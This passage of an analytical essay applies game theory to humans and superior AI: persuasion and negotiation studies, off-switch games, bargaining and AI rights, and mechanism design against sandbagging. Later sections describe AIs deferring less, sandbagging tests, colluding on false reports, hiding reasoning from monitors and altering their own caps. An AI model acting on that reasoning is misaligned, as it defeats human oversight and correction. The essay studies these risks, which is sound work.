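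In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees, each given a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run led to actual exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two runs, while in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

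For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

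The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They gave Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They saw the results of all four runs before learning which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody could tell the difference. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made both models, and it has since replaced both.

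Better negotiators can also increase the total gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain negotiations with private information, the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint value, compared with 91.0% for the least capable. Suppose two weak agents achieve $91 of a possible $100 and split it equally, getting $45.50 each. If replacing one of them with a strong agent raised the total to $98.90, the remaining weak agent would be better off only if it got more than about 46% of the total.

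In theory, even the best negotiator can gain only a limited amount. If a bike is worth $30 to its owner and $70 to a buyer, skilful bargaining can move the price only within that range, because either of them can refuse a price outside it. But a seller who can change how much the buyer wants the bike can also change the most the buyer will pay.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change people's minds. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems included GPT-5.4,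 Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
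| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the best could win £1,000. Many came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it sent almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when slowed down, so its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply.

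In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers by text, so AI might be less persuasive against a trusted friend or in face-to-face conversation.

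### Why persuasion is a problem for the theory

In a standard game, the players' preferences are fixed before anyone speaks. A message can affect a player's choice only by giving her information. She updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule, based on how likely the message would have been if each possibility were true.

In the loan game, suppose Ann gains $20 if the machine repays her and loses $100 if it doesn't. She should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%. She thinks it is 70%, so she refuses. The machine then promises to repay. If it would have made the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it, the promise is no evidence, and she should still think 70%. But if the machine is eloquent enough to make her 90% confident, she lends, expecting to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8. If 70% was right, she loses 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = $16 on average.

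Bayes' rule also implies that Ann can't expect a conversation to raise her confidence on average. If she did expect that, she should already be more confident. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved in one direction on average, but this doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. They may have underestimated how good the arguments would be, especially as the debaters had picked positions they thought they could argue well.

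Other results are harder to explain as sound inference. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When more of the claims were inaccurate, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A careful reader can believe a false claim she has no way to check, but she should then give less weight to all claims from a source she can't check.

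Someone who donates more after talking to an AI may have learned what the charity does with the money, or she may have come to care more about children abroad. Game theory can handle the first explanation, but it needs an added rule for how preferences change to handle the second. If her preferences did change, the donation might be a mistake by her old preferences and a good choice by her new ones, and the theory doesn't determine which should count.

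Persuasion also weakens the protection a person gets from being able to refuse. Ann can guarantee herself 0 by keeping her money, but this helps only if she still wants to keep it after reading the machine's messages. She may do better not to read them at all. In the standard model, she could never expect to gain from this if the machine couldn't tell whether she had read them, because a player who updates her beliefs correctly can't expect to lose by secretly learning more.

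### From laboratory games to a superior player

It is unclear what a language model has at stake in these games. An experimenter can make people care more by raising the prize from £3 to £300, but changing the number in a model's instructions may have no comparable effect. A model that can recognize an experiment might also behave differently when its choices have real consequences.

The experiments also fix the rules. The models in Project Deal could haggle over a bike, but they couldn't change how the market worked or choose who would take part. A player superior in every domain would have more ways to get what it wanted. If it couldn't win a negotiation, for instance, it might persuade the other player to give up protections such as a bank guarantee or an independent survey.

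The AI systems in these experiments also had uneven abilities. GPT-4 was good at protecting its own interests but bad at taking turns, and the most persuasive models lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write at human speed. A player that outperformed people at everything would presumably not share these weaknesses, so the models' failures are weak evidence about how it would behave, and their successes may be better evidence. If Opus could get a better price without the other side noticing, a much more capable negotiator could presumably do so too if it wanted to.

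## Which game models of humans and a superior AI still hold?

People can also use game theory to plan how to deal with a powerful machine. Researchers have argued that a machine could have reason to let people switch it off, that trade could encourage it to stay peaceful, and that well-chosen rewards could make it show its real abilities. These arguments depend on different players being rational. Deference to a human depends on her judging well, so it becomes harder to justify as the machine's own judgement improves. A reward scheme works only if the machine chooses its best response, which a more capable machine should do better.

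### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which such a machine would still let a human switch it off. In the game, the machine wants to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what she wants. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0.

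| | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine waits | U | 0 |
| Machine acts at once | U | U |
| Machine switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the machine doesn't wait, it can either act, which has an expected value of E[U], or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

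Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would harm her.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. That threshold is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and this is no coincidence. If the machine thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. It should wait only if e is below 1 − p. In this example, then, the machine defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. A machine that is 99% sure of its judgement should ignore a human who is wrong 2% of the time.

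Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. People might look much like the toddler to a machine that understood their interests better than they did.

The human in the original model does better than a fixed error rate suggests, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how error-prone she is. This is quantal response with λ equal to 1/β. If β is 10, she is wrong 27% of the time when U is +10 or −10, but only 0.7% of the time when it is +50 or −50. This pattern is plausible for someone who understands what is at stake, but less so for someone judging a plan whose consequences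 she can't follow.

### How superiority weakens the argument

Learning also reduces the machine's reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the machine's uncertainty about U disappears. A machine that has learned everything it can from people about their preferences gains nothing more by consulting them, a related difficulty that Arbital calls the "problem of fully updated deference".

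Even a small penalty for waiting can then change what the machine should do. With the payoffs above, a machine that is 99% sure expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting for a human who never errs. It should act at once if waiting lowers its payoff by more than 0.1. A very fast machine might lose a lot by waiting for a person, since it could do a great deal in the time she takes to answer. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results require that getting her answer carries no penalty.

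Other researchers have changed the remaining assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, allows for other kinds of human irrationality and uses Harsanyi's method for unknown payoffs to handle the machine's uncertainty about U. In 2018, Ryan Carey examined what happens if the machine's payoffs differ from the human's.

The off-switch game depends most on the assumption that the human and the machine share a payoff. If the machine instead gets 10 for acting regardless of what the human wants, letting her decide can only lower its payoff, and uncertainty about her utility gives it no reason to wait. The game therefore explains how a machine that already shares a person's payoff might treat her decisions, but not how to build such a machine.

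### When the machine sees what the human cannot

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows, which is odd if the machine is superior. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player know something the other doesn't. They kept the shared payoffs and the rational human, and still found that the machine should sometimes bypass her.

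In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that is either legacy, which works on version 1.0, or modern, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
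|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from saying yes, so she says no. With version 2.0, she expects 2, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the assistant get a higher shared payoff if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, even though this bypasses the human half the time. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern. She says no to version 1.0 and yes to version 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

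Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer to her without loss, and that a machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. A player that outperforms people in every domain would often be close to the second case. This result is a more serious problem for the off-switch argument than human error is, because even a perfectly rational human has nothing to add if the machine already knows what she knows, including what she wants.

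Giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. A second version of the file example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask. She says yes only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking. When it asks, she knows that the code is type B and refuses only on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. Her extra information is worth more if she can infer the type of code from the fact that the assistant asked.

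If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, it can again defer to the human every time without loss. This isn't guaranteed if it can send only a limited number of different messages, and allowing one more message can sometimes make it defer less. People's limited ability to understand a superior machine would have the same effect as limiting its messages, however much it was willing to explain.

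These results concern what maximizes the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may leave out things people care about. Someone might reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to have a machine that always asks.

### Dividing the gains from a deal

If a machine has goals of its own, people may have to bargain with it. The standard model is the Nash bargaining solution, from the same John Nash as the equilibrium. Each player has an outside option, which is what she gets if they fail to agree. If the players' payoffs are u₁ and u₂ and their outside options are d₁ and d₂, the solution is the agreement that maximizes

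(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash proved in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions. The agreement must leave no way to help one player without harming the other. Players in identical positions must get the same. The agreement must not change if we rescale either player's utility, or if we remove options that the players wouldn't have chosen.

Suppose a machine and a human can divide 100 units, and utility is proportional to units. If each has an outside option of 10, meaning it gets 10 without a deal, agreeing creates a surplus of 80. They share it equally and get 50 each. If the machine's outside option is 80 instead, the surplus is 10, so the machine gets 85 and the human 15. In the table, the human's outside option is always 10.

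| Machine's outside option | Machine gets | Human gets | Human's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| 95 | 95 (no deal) | 10 (no deal) | 0 |

The formula assumes that both players know the payoffs and bargain equally well, so the machine's superior intelligence can affect the split only through the outside options. A machine that bargained better would take more of the surplus. If it took 90%, outside options of 10 each would lead to a split of 82 and 18, and outside options of 80 and 10 to a split of 89 and 11. A machine able to commit to a final offer, like the leaders described earlier, could take nearly all of the surplus.

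As in the sale of the bike, the human can refuse any offer, so she gets at least 10 in all of these cases, even against a better negotiator. But being able to refuse doesn't protect her from a machine that can lower her outside option. If the machine could take her 10 units when talks failed, her outside option would be 0.

### Could legal rights keep the peace?

An AI system currently has no outside option under the law, because it is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict more likely. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a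 stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are probably in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower or destroy the other.

They doubt that two simpler legal changes would help. Threatening the AI with punishment has little effect if it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to make credible, since people might change their minds as AI becomes more capable. The promise also helps one side only by making the other worse off.

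Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no victim would be left to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer treatment. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and war would end all future bargains, so the accumulated value of trade could exceed what either side would gain by attacking.

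The robbers' payoffs can illustrate the argument if we replace refusing with peace and confessing with attack. Let T be the value of trade to each side if both stay peaceful.

| | Machine: peace | Machine: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: peace | 3 + T, 3 + T | 0, 4 |
| Humans: attack | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without trade, T is 0 and attacking is dominant. Once T is above 1, peace is the best response to peace. But attack is still the best response to attack, so each side also needs some confidence that the other will be peaceful. If one side thinks the other will be peaceful with probability q, its expected payoff is (3 + T)q from peace and 4q + 2(1 − q) from attack. Peace is at least as good if q is at least 2/(1 + T), which is 50% when T is 3 and about 18% when T is 10. Valuable trade can therefore keep the peace between players who don't trust each other much.

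If the machine's superiority were greater, it might need human trade less, which would lower its T. It might also win a war with fewer losses, which would raise its payoff from attacking peaceful humans above 4. If T is 3 and a successful attack is worth 10 to the machine, it does better by attacking, even though trade is valuable.

### Would a superior machine need anything from people?

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some valuable activities for a while. For the period after that, their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or repair 10 pumps in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one pump. The machine gives up 10 reports for each pump it repairs, while the person gives up only one. If the machine trades her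 five reports for a repair, it ends up with five more reports than if it had repaired the pump itself, and she ends up with four more than if she had spent the hour writing.

This reasoning assumes that the machine's time is scarce. Suppose the machine can run another copy of itself for an hour using resources worth two reports. The copy repairs 10 pumps in that hour, so the machine would now give the person at most a fifth of a report for each repair. She would do better to write reports for herself, so the trade ends. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns, or that the machine gains more by trading with her than by taking the land or electricity she uses.

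In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks that ants could do many useful jobs for people, and that we don't hire them because we can't talk to them, even to warn them to get out of the way. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want or couldn't simply take. People who expect little trade between AI and humans often compare it to the lack of trade between humans and ants, a comparison Grace finds "broadly wrong". A machine could talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't exist. But she accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants that could communicate would be to people.

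Dogs count against the view that communication is enough for negotiation. People can communicate with dogs and use their work, but instead of negotiating with dogs, they breed them to want to do what people want. A machine that could change people's preferences, or build something to replace people, might do that instead of paying them.

The case for rights is therefore stronger for a machine that is roughly as powerful as people than for one that is far superior. Enforcement is also more plausible against the weaker machine, because a contract binds a machine only if a court can make it pay or if it values future trade enough to keep its word. People would also have to watch for unforeseen loopholes and for offers that seem attractive only because people lack the machine's information. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights they propose would leave many routes to catastrophic conflict,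 but defend these rights as a foundation on which the law could later place duties on AIs.

### Rewarding an AI for showing what it can do

A designer can choose the rules of a game so that rational players will do what she wants. Economists call this mechanism design. In one well-known auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding $100 is then a dominant strategy for someone who values a painting at $100. Bidding more changes the result only if she wins and has to pay more than $100, and bidding less changes it only if she loses a painting she could have bought for less than $100. This is true however clever the other bidders are. But if there are only two bidders and they agree beforehand that one will stay away, the other pays almost nothing.

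*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), applies this approach to AI systems whose goals and abilities people don't know. One application is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test. Leading AI companies decide how to release a model partly by testing its capabilities, so a model might get more freedom by hiding some of them.

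In a scaled-up version of their example, an AI chooses a number, such as an amount to spend in thousands of dollars, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The AI knows the right amount but wants to exceed it by a fixed amount, called its bias. People don't know the right amount, so they set a cap, and their loss is the square of the AI's error. A low cap limits overspending but also prevents large payments that are right. If people know the AI's bias, the best cap is 100 minus the bias.

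Suppose there are two equally likely types of AI. The weaker type can handle amounts up to 90, and the stronger type up to 100. People want to use a test to give each type its ideal cap.

| | Weaker AI's bias | Weaker AI's ideal cap | Stronger AI's bias | Stronger AI's ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the stronger AI is better aligned | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| If the stronger AI is worse aligned | 10 | 90 | 40 | 60 |

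If the stronger AI is better aligned, the test works perfectly, because the stronger AI gets a looser cap by showing its full ability and the weaker one can't pass the harder test. If the stronger AI is worse aligned, it can fail on purpose and get the cap of 90 meant for the weaker one. People can remove that incentive only by never giving a low score a looser cap than a high score. Their best option is then to give both types a cap of about 71, whatever their scores.

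Bergemann and colleagues proved that these conclusions hold for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, people do as well as if they knew everything about the AI. If bias rises with ability, testing the AI does no better than setting a single common cap. The common cap still helps. In the second case above, it cuts people's average loss from about 630 to 470, and the loss would be about 420 if people could tell the two types apart.

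The test stops helping if more capable systems are harder to align, which is a discouraging result for anyone who expects them to be. In a middle case, moderately capable systems are the most biased. People should then give a range of systems the same cap, but relax it for those that show they are capable enough to be well aligned.

### What the reward scheme assumes

The AI must respond to the incentives that the rules create. Superior ability makes this assumption more plausible, because a more capable AI should be better at finding its best response. The AI may not even need to understand the test, because if developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the behaviour that survives may be what they fail to catch. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as an evolutionary route to the same result. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5, when asked, can distinguish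 tests from real use.

The rules must also stay fixed after the AI takes the test. Suppose a company promises not to tighten the cap after a high score, but then finds the score alarming. An AI that expects the company to break its promise has a reason to underperform. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses a model in which test results affect later deployment. In this model, the AI shows its full ability if the results have no effect on its future, and underperforms more as their effect grows. A company may therefore have to choose between getting accurate results and acting on them.

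Another assumption is that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. The assumption is reasonable for a test that requires solving a hard problem under supervision, but it fails if the AI can find the answers elsewhere.

Bergemann and colleagues leave the prevention of collusion to future work, but one of their examples shows why it matters. Two AIs each receive a private signal about whether an action is safe. With probability 1/2 the action is safe and both see green. Otherwise, one of them, chosen at random, sees red and the other sees green. People want both AIs to go ahead only when the action is safe, but the AIs always prefer to go ahead. The scheme cancels that preference, forbids departures from the agreed plan and awards points based on both reports. These are the points, multiplied by nine to avoid fractions.

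| An AI's own report | If the other reports green | If the other reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 7 | 1 |
| Red | 9 | −9 |

An AI that sees green assigns a 2/3 probability to the other AI having seen green too. If the other AI is honest, the first expects 5 points from reporting green and 3 from reporting red. An AI that sees red knows the other saw green, so it gets 9 points from reporting red and 7 from reporting green. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and people always get the action they want.

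But honest AIs average only 6 points each, according to the following calculation, which isn't in the paper. Each gets 7 when the action is safe, but one gets 9 and the other 1 when it's unsafe. If both always report green, each gets 7 every time, and they go ahead even when the action is unsafe. Each could gain by breaking this agreement and reporting red, so it would collapse between players who can't commit to it. Programs that can read each other's code could enforce it by the same method that lets two charitable funds cooperate.

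### Can a weaker monitor control a stronger AI?

People might use a weaker but more trusted AI to monitor a stronger one. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor can see the stronger AI's bias but doesn't know the right action, and it may be biased itself. It might only be able to approve or reject the stronger AI's involvement, with a fixed action of 50 as the fallback, or it could choose which actions to permit or set the stronger AI's rewards. The table gives people's average loss for a monitor with a bias of 10, on the same scale as before.

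| Monitor's power | Stronger AI's bias is 0 | Stronger AI's bias is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 900 |
| Choose permitted actions | 27 | 633 |
| Set rewards | 100 | 100 |

A monitor that sets rewards can steer the stronger AI exactly, but it steers towards its own preferred action, which is 10 above the right one. This greatly improves the outcome if the stronger AI is badly biased and worsens it if it isn't. Bergemann and colleagues stop the monitor's bias from affecting the outcome by letting it choose only from a menu of reward schedules, each designed to cancel one possible bias. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the stronger AI will sometimes take an extreme action that is very bad by the monitor's own preferences. The monitor therefore picks the right schedule, and the stronger AI takes the right action. People need to know only an upper limit on the size of the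 monitor's bias.

The result that a weak and biased monitor could control a stronger AI perfectly depends on the monitor seeing the AI's bias. One way to see the bias is to read the AI's written reasoning, but Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and others that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. A superior AI would presumably be better at hiding them.

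All of these designs also assume that the AI can't change the rules. The AI chooses a report and an action, and the designer's rewards and prohibitions then apply automatically. In practice, a spending cap is a setting in a computer system, and a reward is a number that a program records. An AI that could alter these could loosen its cap without failing any test, and calculating the best cap more accurately wouldn't stop it.
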